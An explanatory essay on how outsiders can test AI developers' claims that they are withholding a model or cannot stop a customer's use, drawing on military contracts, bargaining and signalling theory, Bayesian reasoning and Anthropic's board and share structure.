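# Who Controls an AI Developer's Deployment Decisions, and How to Test Claims of Restraint

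## What it means to control a deployment decision

Companies that build or sell AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, decide who may use a model, from what date and on what terms. A deployment decision is a decision to make a model available inside the company or to a customer, or to change or withdraw that availability later. Outsiders learn of these decisions mostly from the companies' own statements. The claims "we are holding this back" and "we cannot hold them back" need different checks.

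A claim of restraint is a developer's statement that it is withholding, limiting or pausing a model or a use of it. In late September 2026, for example, OpenAI said it had held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A claim of inability is a developer's statement that it cannot stop a unit, partner or customer from using a model in a certain way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to making one in March 2026, days after the company agreed to supply models for classified work at the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told staff, according to an unnamed source in NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over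 Pentagon Decisions*.

A developer that claims restraint implies that it controlled the deployment decision, while one that claims it had no choice denies this. Either claim can be false, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not go on public sale, but they could not tell from this whether OpenAI's own staff kept using it.

### The parties to a military deployment

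A model on its way to a soldier's screen passes through several hands, and each party along the way can stop something different.

| Party | What it decides | What it can usually stop |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Who runs the developer, and which large risks it accepts | A release, by overruling or replacing the chief executive |
| Chief executive | Whether a model goes out, and whether the company signs a contract | A release or a contract |
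| Product or government unit | Which version the customer gets, with what filters and terms | A delivery or an update |
| Cloud host | Where the model runs and which accounts can reach it | Any use on its own servers |
| Defence contractor that integrates the model | How the model connects to military data and software | Any use through its own product |
| End user | What to ask the model and what to do with the answer | Its own use |

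Contracts shift these powers from one party to another. AI companies sell to the US military directly or through prime contractors (the firms that hold the main contract), subcontractors and technology partners. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* lists several places where the software may run: the agency's systems, the contractor's systems, another environment the customer controls, or the AI company's own servers. The developer is also the host only in the last case.

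Anthropic had a limited role in the Department of War's deployment of Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model for national security users. The Department had used Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. In a lawsuit over the Department's blacklisting of Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that cloud providers and the Department tested each new version after Anthropic supplied it, and that the Department decided when to put it into operation (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

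### Three tests of control

Controlling a use of a model requires the right to decide whether to allow it, the practical means to prevent or end it, and the ability to see how people are using the model. The right to decide comes from a law, a corporate charter, an internal procedure or a contract. The means of stopping a use include refusing a release, revoking access and shutting down a server. Whoever has control must also see prompts, outputs or logs soon enough to know when to stop a use.

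A party can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose a developer has the right to forbid a navy from using its model to choose targets, and does so in the contract. The model runs on a ship's air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks, so the developer can neither see a breach nor stop one. A technician at a cloud company may be able to cut power to the servers running an army's model, but she has no say over how the army uses it, and encryption hides the prompts from her. An analyst at a defence contractor who reads a model's logs may spot a forbidden use, but he has no administrator's password with which to stop it, and his firm's contract gives it no say in what the customer asks.

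Anthropic's position resembled that of the navy's supplier. Its usage policy, the contract terms that say what a customer may not do with a model, was "a purely contractual limit" at the Department of War, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy and could not directly see what the Department did. Software on Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

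Microsoft had the right and the means to stop the Israeli military from using its services, but could not see enough of how the military used them. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) reported that it had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had breached the company's terms, but added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did in clouds that other companies supported. On 6 August The Guardian reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Fifty days later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) thanked the newspaper, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer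 privacy commitments".

The same tests make sense of two statements from OpenAI that seem to conflict. Altman told staff that the company had no say over operations. Yet OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software around a model that monitors, filters or blocks requests and outputs. OpenAI runs that software itself, in the cloud, and expects it to reveal any breach of the company's red lines. The contract lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI therefore claims little right over lawful operations but considerable capability and visibility. Its post offers no outside evidence for either of the latter two.

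### Formal authority, real authority and the state as customer

Economists have long distinguished the right to decide from effective control over decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the first formal authority and the second real authority. It studies a principal who delegates a task to an agent with his own interests and information. Companies contain chains of such pairs. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

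In the model, an agent recommends a project to a principal who may overrule him. She learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and he does with probability *e*. Learning costs effort. An informed principal picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the agent has learned anything, she accepts his favourite, because a blind choice of her own could turn out worse. She expects *αB* from it, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his favourite serves her. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. With *g*(*E*) as her cost of learning, her expected payoff is:

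*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

In an invented example, a busy chief executive properly examines one proposal in ten (*E* = 0.1), and her government sales unit is well informed 80% of the time (*e* = 0.8). The unit's preference then prevails in 72% of cases and hers in 10%, although she could overrule the unit every time. If the two want nearly the same things (*α* = 0.9), her expected gain is about 0.75*B*, before subtracting the effort of learning about proposals. If their preferences mostly differ (*α* = 0.2), it drops to about 0.24*B*.

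Overload and urgency both shift real authority to the agent, as does a rule that several superiors must agree before anyone intervenes. Secrecy should have the same effect because it makes information harder for the principal to obtain, and a classified contract with a deadline combines several of these pressures. The model assumes that the principal can always reverse a decision once she knows enough to want to, but a developer whose AI system is on a warship cannot do so even when fully informed. Stop capability therefore needs a separate test.

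An AI developer is both an agent and a principal. It is the agent of its owners, who delegate the running of the business to it. It is also, more loosely, the agent of regulators, who leave much of the testing and reporting to the developer, which knows its models better than they do. The developer is the principal of its own units. It sets their tasks and can replace their managers, so it has formal authority over them even where it has lost real authority.

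A customer, by contrast, buys a product and uses it for its own ends rather than carrying out a task for the developer. A usage policy does create something like a principal's monitoring problem, because the customer has made promises that the developer would like to check. But the developer can't give the customer orders or dismiss the customer's staff, so its main remedy is to stop supplying the product.

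A state is even less like the developer's agent, because it also makes the rules and can punish the seller. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". The following month he gave Anthropic three days to accept such terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The Department also supervises its suppliers' models, which makes it the principal and the developer its agent. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes procurement guidance that gives contractors 15 business days to answer a notice that a model's outputs appear to breach federal standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

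Some of this is defensible, because elected governments, unlike companies, answer for the use of force. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly accepted that military decisions belong to the Department. A developer that disclaims any right over operations may only be describing who ought to decide. The disclaimer does not settle whether the developer could refuse to supply a tool for a particular operation.

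### Four kinds of inability

"We cannot stop them" can describe four quite different situations, and the developer's share of the blame changes with each.

A developer is truly unable to stop a use of its model when nothing it can do would end that use and it did not give up the means to stop it in an earlier agreement. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run them on their own machines. The developer is responsible for how well it guarded the weights and for warning the people at risk, but it would be harsh to hold it responsible for everything the thieves do afterwards.

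Chosen inability results when a developer weakens a capability or gives up a right that let it control deployment. Google reportedly did both in April 2026. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, the deal also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". A developer in this position can't use its inability as an excuse, because it is responsible for its decision to sign, judged by what it knew then about likely uses and what it received in exchange.

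Which of these two kinds applies can depend on the date. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the model was running on the Department's systems. On that evidence, it had no control during operations. But it had agreed to supply models on those terms, and OpenAI's later contract suggests that the Department would accept a developer-run safety stack from at least one supplier. (Amodei reportedly called this arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo.) It is unknown whether Anthropic could have obtained something similar in 2025. A developer may also have influence before delivery. The federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the government in a parallel case, relied on the facts that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain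 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Sometimes a developer can stop a use of its technology but fears the consequences. Those consequences can be severe, even for a developer that only refuses to drop existing restrictions. Anthropic had an agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million and refused to drop two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. A company that foresees such treatment and says "we cannot" means that it is unwilling to accept the consequences. That may be defensible, depending on the harm it leaves in place, but the developer is still responsible for the use, along with whoever would impose those consequences.

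The remaining case is feigned inability, where the developer denies having a means of control that it could reasonably use. It is then responsible for both the use it failed to prevent and the deception. None of the companies discussed here has been caught doing this, but Microsoft's conduct shows how hard it is to tell feigned inability from the real kind. Microsoft acted in September 2025 on evidence from its own business records, including figures on the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The public facts fit two explanations of why it didn't act sooner. Storage volumes mean little until someone alleges what the files contain, and Microsoft described the August allegations as "additional and precise", so it may have had little reason to check before then. Or it may have avoided looking, which would have let it truthfully report that it had seen nothing.

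### What would move a claim from one kind to another

A single successful stop disproves a developer's claim that it cannot stop, at least for that type of deployment, but repeated inaction doesn't prove the claim, because the developer may have been able to stop and chosen not to. An outsider who has only the developer's statement should therefore not assign it to any of the four kinds. A statement that the developer must give something up to make (a costly signal) deserves more weight than one that requires no sacrifice, but it can't show whether the developer has a means of stopping the deployment.

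To accept a claim of true inability, an outsider would need to see that the deployment has no network connection back to the developer, no remaining developer login and no route for remote updates. Someone other than the developer should confirm this. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from its own head of public sector, which would ordinarily make it weak. It was stronger here because the Department, which ran the systems and had strong reason to contradict him, described no technical means by which Anthropic could interfere and reported no finding of malfeasance from its own audit. The outsider would also need the bargaining history, because an earlier draft that kept a shut-off right, or a rival's contract with the same customer that contains one, would suggest chosen inability.

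An outsider can reclassify a claim as "too costly" after seeing evidence that the developer can cut off access and that doing so would cause it a loss. An account that the developer can suspend would show that it can cut off access. OpenAI says it has the right to terminate for breach, but that right would show the same only if termination also cuts off access. The loss needs its own evidence, such as a dated threat or a contract whose loss the developer can put a figure on.

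Showing that a developer is feigning an inability to stop a model requires evidence that it has the means to do so and knows that it does. Internal messages in which staff discuss those means would show knowledge. So would a past case in which the developer cut off the same customer for another reason, such as an unpaid bill, using the system it now says it doesn't have. A developer under suspicion could clear itself by trying and failing to stop the model in front of a competent witness who has checked that the attempt is genuine.

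## When a claim of inability or restraint is believable

### What a developer gains by saying its hands are tied

A developer that says it cannot stop a use of its model escapes some of the blame if the use goes wrong, because few people condemn a company for failing to do the impossible, and critics tend to turn to whoever could have acted. A developer can cite competition as its excuse just as well as technical limits. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make hard decisions about safety "under competitive and geopolitical pressures", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. These pressures are real, but a company that felt none of them could publish the same sentence just as easily.

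A binding constraint also helps a developer refuse a demand. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a founding text of bargaining theory. The other side will press a negotiator who is free to give way, because it knows he would rather concede than lose the deal, but it has no reason to press one who can't. Schelling later quoted the book's central idea in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

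Suppose an AI developer wants to keep a ban on one military use in its contract. The contract is worth $100 million to the developer with the ban and $60 million without it, because the forbidden use would drive away staff and other customers. Both are better than no contract, so a customer that knows these figures can hold out until the developer drops the ban. Now suppose the developer has signed an enforceable undertaking to pay a charity $80 million if it ever drops the ban. Dropping it would leave the developer $20 million worse off than having no contract, so its refusal is believable, and a customer that prefers the restricted contract to none will accept the ban. If the customer prefers no contract, the developer loses the $60 million it could have had by dropping the ban. The undertaking also has to be public, because a customer that doesn't know about it will keep pressing the developer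 to drop the ban.

A negotiator can also point to constraints imposed by the people he represents. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described a head of government as bargaining at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and the other with the legislators, parties and interest groups at home who must ratify the result. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win ratification the "win-set". A large win-set makes a deal more likely, but it also invites pressure, because the other side knows the negotiator could concede more. If the win-set is small, he can say that he would gladly agree but could never get the deal past his legislature. Every negotiator therefore has a reason to understate what his own side would accept.

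The head of an AI company is in much the same position. She can tell the Department of War that her researchers would resign over a certain clause, and tell her researchers that the Department would never sign without it. Altman's remark to OpenAI's staff that they do not get to make operational decisions may have been a claim of the second kind, though it may simply have described the contract. An outsider who obtains both statements can test them against what happens. If both were true, the company could not sign without losing its researchers, so if it signs and they stay, she overstated at least one constraint.

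Admitting inability can hurt the speaker too. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the promise ratified at home. Other governments are wary of a partner who may fail to deliver, so a negotiator wants to appear both reliable and constrained, sure to get this deal ratified but unable to ratify one slightly worse for his side. An AI developer faces the same difficulty. A hospital wants a supplier that can shut down a faulty model. A regulator told that a company cannot recall its model may forbid that kind of deployment, and a plaintiff's lawyer will ask why the company sold something it could not control.

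A claim of inability is more believable when the speaker expects its audience to punish the admission. A developer accused of planning to sabotage a customer's operations benefits from showing that it has no means of doing so. The same admission can hurt the developer when a legislator asks why it sold to that customer at all, because it would then much rather be able to say that it can shut the system off.

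### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false. It can still be informative when the speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, a developer and a cloud host that both want to end an outage have no reason to lie to each other about its cause. Even between rivals, statements that carry no obvious penalty sometimes seem to matter. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* considers a case in which Germany conveyed its position to Russia through private channels. German leaders faced no explicit penalty and did not stake their reputation before a domestic audience, so theories that base credibility on those two things do not readily explain the case. Cheap talk about who controls a military deployment is less likely to be informative, because the developer, its customer and the public often want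 different things.

Where interests diverge, outsiders can look for a costly signal. The cost alone proves nothing; it has to be lower for an honest speaker than for a bluffer. Let *B* be what the speaker gains if its audience believes it, *C*ₕ the cost of the signal to an honest speaker and *C*ᵦ the cost to a bluffer. The signal separates the two when

*C*ₕ < *B* < *C*ᵦ

Suppose a developer says it has no remote shut-off, and being believed is worth $50 million to it. It could invite an inspector to search its systems for one, at a cost of $5 million in fees and disruption. An honest developer would come out ahead. A lying developer would also lose, say, $100 million in lawsuits and lost contracts when the inspector found the switch, so it would not invite the inspection. A $5 million advertising campaign about the company's honesty would not show whether the claim was true, because it would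 cost an honest developer and a lying one the same.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer later if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard them make a threat. Or they can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. An AI developer would tie its hands by signing a contract to pay existing customers damages if it releases a withheld model. Money it has already spent on a testing laboratory is a sunk cost.

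In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never send one and then back down when challenged. Roughly, if bluffers were willing to send a signal, its audience would discount it, and a determined leader would switch to a stronger one that bluffers would not copy. Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands. They lose nothing extra by keeping a promise, whereas money spent on a signal is gone either way. Tying their hands does create a greater risk of war, because they then have to fight if challenged. A developer that has publicly sworn off a use runs a similar but smaller risk, since it may have to abandon a negotiation that it could otherwise have settled.

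Real actors do bluff, and Fearon himself was puzzled that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model fails in some actual cases. Part of the explanation may be that few signals only sink costs or only tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilisation does both, because it also raises the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible in a model with both effects. An AI developer's spending on safety tests is mixed in a different way, because the company can't recover the money but gets a better product to sell. An outsider should therefore not count the whole sum as a sacrifice.

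A more radical objection is that hardly anyone ties their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War crises that states keep their commitments flexible because they fear that a binding one would drag them into the wrong war. Developers also seem to prefer flexibility. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's pledge to pause scaling or delay deployment if safety measures fell behind. Before counting a public pledge as tied hands, an outsider should find out who can rewrite it and what consequences they would face for doing so.

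Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) expanded Fearon's two types of costly signal to four, based on when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four types to AI. The examples below come from that report.

| When the sender pays | Cost is the same whatever it does later | Cost depends on whether it keeps its word |
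|---|---|---|
| Now | Sunk costs: large investments in testing infrastructure | Reducible costs: investment in more interpretable models, which can pay off over time |
| Later | Installment costs: continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips in data centres | Tied hands: a public commitment to test models |

Some of these examples are weaker than their labels suggest. A public commitment to test models ties a developer's hands only if someone will notice a skipped test and penalize the developer. A developer can also stop ongoing verification and avoid any further expense. Quek similarly argues that a sender that can stop paying installment costs may also need to tie its hands to be believed.

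Quek also ran experiments on how people judge the four kinds of signal. Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a signal more credible than a free one only when the costs were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments measured whether people found a signal credible, not whether they were right to, but they suggest that small sacrifices of most kinds will do little to make a developer's claims more believable.

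### What the GPT-4 and Claude releases signalled

*Decoding Intentions* tried out its categories on two past releases. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and the tests done on it. CSET found that researchers received the card well, but that it was much less effective as a wider signal of commitment to safety because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had published no such detailed testing for ChatGPT, presumably because it ran on an older model that customers were already using. ChatGPT's launch nevertheless set off a rush, and Google, for example, created a "green lane" to get products through review faster. Whatever OpenAI meant by the card, its audience judged it alongside the company's other actions.

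Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. CSET classified the lost revenue as an installment cost and concluded that the delay made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so her praise for a competitor ran against her own organisation's interest.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had an early Claude before ChatGPT appeared, held it back to avoid starting a race, and lost its market lead as a result, NDTV reported. Amodei is an interested party describing his own motives three years later. The delay did happen, but outsiders would have seen the same delay if the product had been unfinished or the company had lacked the computers to serve it. Lost revenue is evidence of restraint only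 if the product was ready to sell.

Waiting has probably become more expensive since. In an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, the policy analyst Dean Ball says developers depend on the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay leaves them less time to make their finances work. If he is right, holding back a finished model is one of the more expensive signals a developer can send.

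Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, thinks companies benefit from announcing that a model is too dangerous to release broadly. His example is Claude Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model but gave access only to selected technology partners, because it judged the model's hacking skills too dangerous for a broad release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus complains that Anthropic then added some guardrails and sold the technology to anyone with the money. He traces the routine back to 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

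The net cost of restraint is lost sales minus the value of the publicity, and outsiders know neither figure. A later release does not prove that the earlier restraint was a bluff, since the company may have been waiting for the guardrails. The pauses of 2026 are open to the same doubt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that nothing guarantees that OpenAI or Anthropic will give themselves enough time before moving on. A delay shows that a developer has been willing to bear some cost so far, but whether it continues depends on what the developer stands to gain by ending the delay.

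### The condition for a promise of restraint to hold

Let *g* be a developer's gain from breaking a promise of restraint, *p* the probability that someone detects the breach and proves it, and *S* the sanction that follows. Breaking the promise brings *g* for certain and costs *pS* on average. A developer that cares only about money therefore keeps its word when

*pS* ≥ *g*

If a violation would gain $200 million and the chance of detection is 0.5, the sanction must be at least $400 million to deter it. At 0.1, it must be at least $2 billion, and at 0.01, $20 billion. Even 0.01 may be an overestimate for a model on an air-gapped military network, and no contract is likely to contain a $20 billion penalty. Beyond some point, raising the chance of detection is therefore more practical than raising the sanction.

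The formula assumes that the developer keeps the gain even after detection. If a court also takes back the $200 million, the necessary sanction falls to $1.8 billion at *p* = 0.1 and to $200 million at *p* = 0.5. The formula also assumes that the developer can pay. A start-up with $300 million in assets can lose only $300 million, even if the judgment is $2 billion. Besides fines, *S* includes resignations, lost customers and the chief executive's disgrace, although nobody outside the company can estimate these reliably.

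A military customer makes this condition harder to meet, because it may be the one asking the developer to break the promise. It is unlikely to punish a breach it requested, and it may punish the developer for keeping its word. If *K* is the developer's loss from keeping the promise, the condition becomes *pS* ≥ *g* + *K*. The government's retaliation against Anthropic for keeping its two restrictions was a loss of this kind. A promise to the public not to serve some military purpose needs a sanction from someone else, such as staff, courts, investors or commercial customers, who can impose it only if they find out about the breach.

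### How a vendor can keep detection low

The chance of detection depends partly on the developer, which decides how much others can inspect. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a model of this problem with an AI vendor, a deployer that buys its product, and a regulator that can punish the vendor only when it has evidence. The vendor moves first. It chooses its auditability *t*, meaning how open its system is to inspection, and its mitigation *e*, meaning how much it really does to prevent harm. The deployer then decides whether to buy and how much monitoring *m* to carry out. If harm occurs, usable evidence of it emerges with probability

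*p* = 1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*)

where *α* and *β* measure how strongly auditability and monitoring raise the chance. Both help, with diminishing returns. If both are zero, no evidence emerges.

Monitoring costs the deployer money, and in the model it pays only because evidence lets the deployer recover part of its losses, by claiming compensation or threatening to leave. The threat is less credible when the deployer has built its software and working habits around one vendor. Burnat and Davidson therefore divide the recoverable share by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the cost of switching. At *s* = 1 the deployer can recover half of what it could with free switching, and at *s* = 9 a tenth. The deployer monitors until any more monitoring would cost more than it would recover. A locked-in deployer could still find problems, but it stops monitoring sooner because it can do less about them.

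The vendor supplies only the minimum auditability that buyers require, because anything more costs money and helps the regulator build a case. It then invests in mitigation only as far as the expected penalties justify. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 without mitigation, and the socially best level of mitigation reduces it to zero.

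| Setting | Monitoring | Chance of evidence from vendor and deployer | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs (*s* = 9), no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.205 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower switching costs (*s* = 1), no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.260 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower switching costs, strong independent audit | 0 | 0.181 | 0.60 | 0 |

The vendor's auditability is the same in all three rows, so a reader who saw only the vendor's paperwork could not tell a product with a 37% chance of harm from one with none. In the last row, the deployer stops monitoring because there is no harm left to find. The audit raises mitigation because its evidence does not pass through the vendor or rely on the deployer. Mandatory incident reports and liability for the harm itself can also raise mitigation if the reports are complete and the penalties are real.

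For the $200 million promise, a detection rate of 0.205 would require a sanction of about $975 million, and a rate of 0.26 would require about $770 million. Easier switching therefore reduces the required sanction by only about a fifth. These figures are only illustrations, since Burnat and Davidson did not fit their numbers to any real market.

The result depends on several assumptions. Buyers require a fixed minimum of auditability and pay nothing for more, whereas a customer that chose its supplier for openness would give the vendor a reason to exceed the minimum. Monitoring is useful only for recovering losses, but an army that checks an AI system's output to keep its own soldiers alive would keep checking no matter how locked in it was. The model covers one vendor and one round, so it leaves out competitors and long-term reputation, and it assumes everyone knows how risky the product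 is. It also assumes the deployer can see how much mitigation the vendor has done before buying, which real customers often cannot. Burnat and Davidson concede that an audit can itself become a formality, in which case it adds little to the chance of detection.

The model applies fairly directly to a developer's claim that it has limited what its AI can do, because the customer can test the AI and may suffer if the claim is false. It applies badly to a promise that the customer will not misuse the AI, because the customer would be monitoring itself, and lower switching costs would not make it more willing to report its own misuse.

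### How much a claim should change an outsider's mind

Bayes' rule can combine these considerations. It starts with a prior, the probability an outsider gives to a claim before seeing the evidence, and adjusts it according to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The example below uses illustrative numbers. For simplicity, it compares true inability only with the possibility that the developer could stop the use, and leaves out chosen inability.

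Suppose the prior for true inability is 0.3. A developer that truly cannot stop a use says so with probability 0.95. One that could stop it has much the same reasons to deny it, and makes the same claim with probability 0.8. Once the developer has made the claim, the probability that it is true is

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34

The claim has moved belief by four percentage points. It is not worthless, but an outsider could almost ignore it.

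Now suppose an opponent that would gain by showing that the developer can interfere concedes that the developer can't. If the opponent would concede this with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false, the concession is twelve times as likely if the developer's claim is true, and belief in the claim rises from 0.34 to about 0.86. The Department of War was in this position when it did not rebut Anthropic's evidence of inability in court.

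Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so it helps to see how far the result depends on them.

| Change to the example | Belief after the claim and the concession |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| Prior of 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Chance of a mistaken concession 0.15 instead of 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Chance of a mistaken concession 0.3, because the opponent relied on the developer's own account | 0.50 |

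The result depends mostly on the figure of 0.05, which means that an opponent would almost never concede the point wrongly. Even a little carelessness or ignorance on the opponent's side makes the concession much weaker evidence. The last row shows what happens when two pieces of evidence share a source. If the opponent's engineers never examined the system and its lawyers accepted the developer's sworn statement without checking it, the concession largely repeats the original claim. An outsider should find out what the opponent examined before treating the concession as independent evidence.

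Speakers can also learn the test and adapt to it. If outsiders reward claims of inability, developers that could stop a use will make the claim as often as those that can't, and the claim will carry no information. A developer may also look for a friendly opponent. A military customer that wants to reassure its own commanders has good reason to announce that its supplier cannot interfere, whether or not that is true. If it would say so with probability 0.6 when true and 0.5 when false, an outsider's belief in the claim ends at 0.38 rather than 0.86. An outsider has to establish what the opponent wanted when it spoke, since a government may argue that a company is dangerously powerful in one case and harmless in the next.

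An honest developer that knows nobody will take its word has a reason to offer proof, such as attempting a shutdown in front of a witness, so refusing such a test counts against its claim. If developers that cannot stop a use would refuse the test with probability 0.3, and those that can stop it would refuse with probability 0.9, a refusal would lower an outsider's belief in the claim from 0.34 to about 0.15. Secrecy weakens this inference, because a classified contract may prevent even an honest developer from offering the test.

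## Who has the authority to stop a release

A board of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive who decides on releases, and the company's charter determines who chooses the directors. Several people in this chain may have a right to stop a release, but that right has little effect if others can overrule them, dismiss them or rewrite the rule that grants it, or if they learn of a problem too late.

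### The chain of authority at Anthropic

Anthropic had to describe its chain of authority to investors before its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The chain starts with its charter, which makes Anthropic a public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". This duty would give the board a legal defense if it delayed a profitable model on safety grounds.

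The charter's public benefit purpose doesn't require the board to delay any particular release. Under Delaware law, directors meet their balancing duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Members of the public can't sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can do so. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the offering price as $83, at which $2 million buys about 24,100 shares.

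The share classes determine who chooses the directors. Public investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through Founder LLC, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four founders control that vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. They don't need to own much of the company to do so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had only about 2% of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which it uses to elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company.

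Investors without general voting rights can still influence a developer's decisions. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI blogger thezvi, reports that Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, which have no general voting rights. But *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long halt that reduced revenue could put that money at risk.

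News reports usually say that the trust elects four of the seven directors. An Associated Press article, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, describes a weaker power. The trust elects three directors on its own, and stockholders elect another three, with the founders' share deciding the result. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most board seats, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

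Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model and the trust wants the board to stop him. A majority of a full board is four votes. The trust can replace its own three directors until they agree with it, but it needs a fourth vote from the seventh director or one of the founders' three. The trust can't remove the seventh director by itself, even if that director sides with the chief executive.

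The rules that bind the trustees are in a separate trust agreement. In early October, the LessWrong user loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that neither this agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. Anthropic has said that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. After reading the share-offering document filed on 26 October, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on special matters like this through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity.

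In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Six AI companies, including Anthropic, accepted a term on board committees in a voluntary White House accord that September. An outsider would need the committee's charter, or the board resolution that created it, to tell whether the committee can halt a release or only advise on one.

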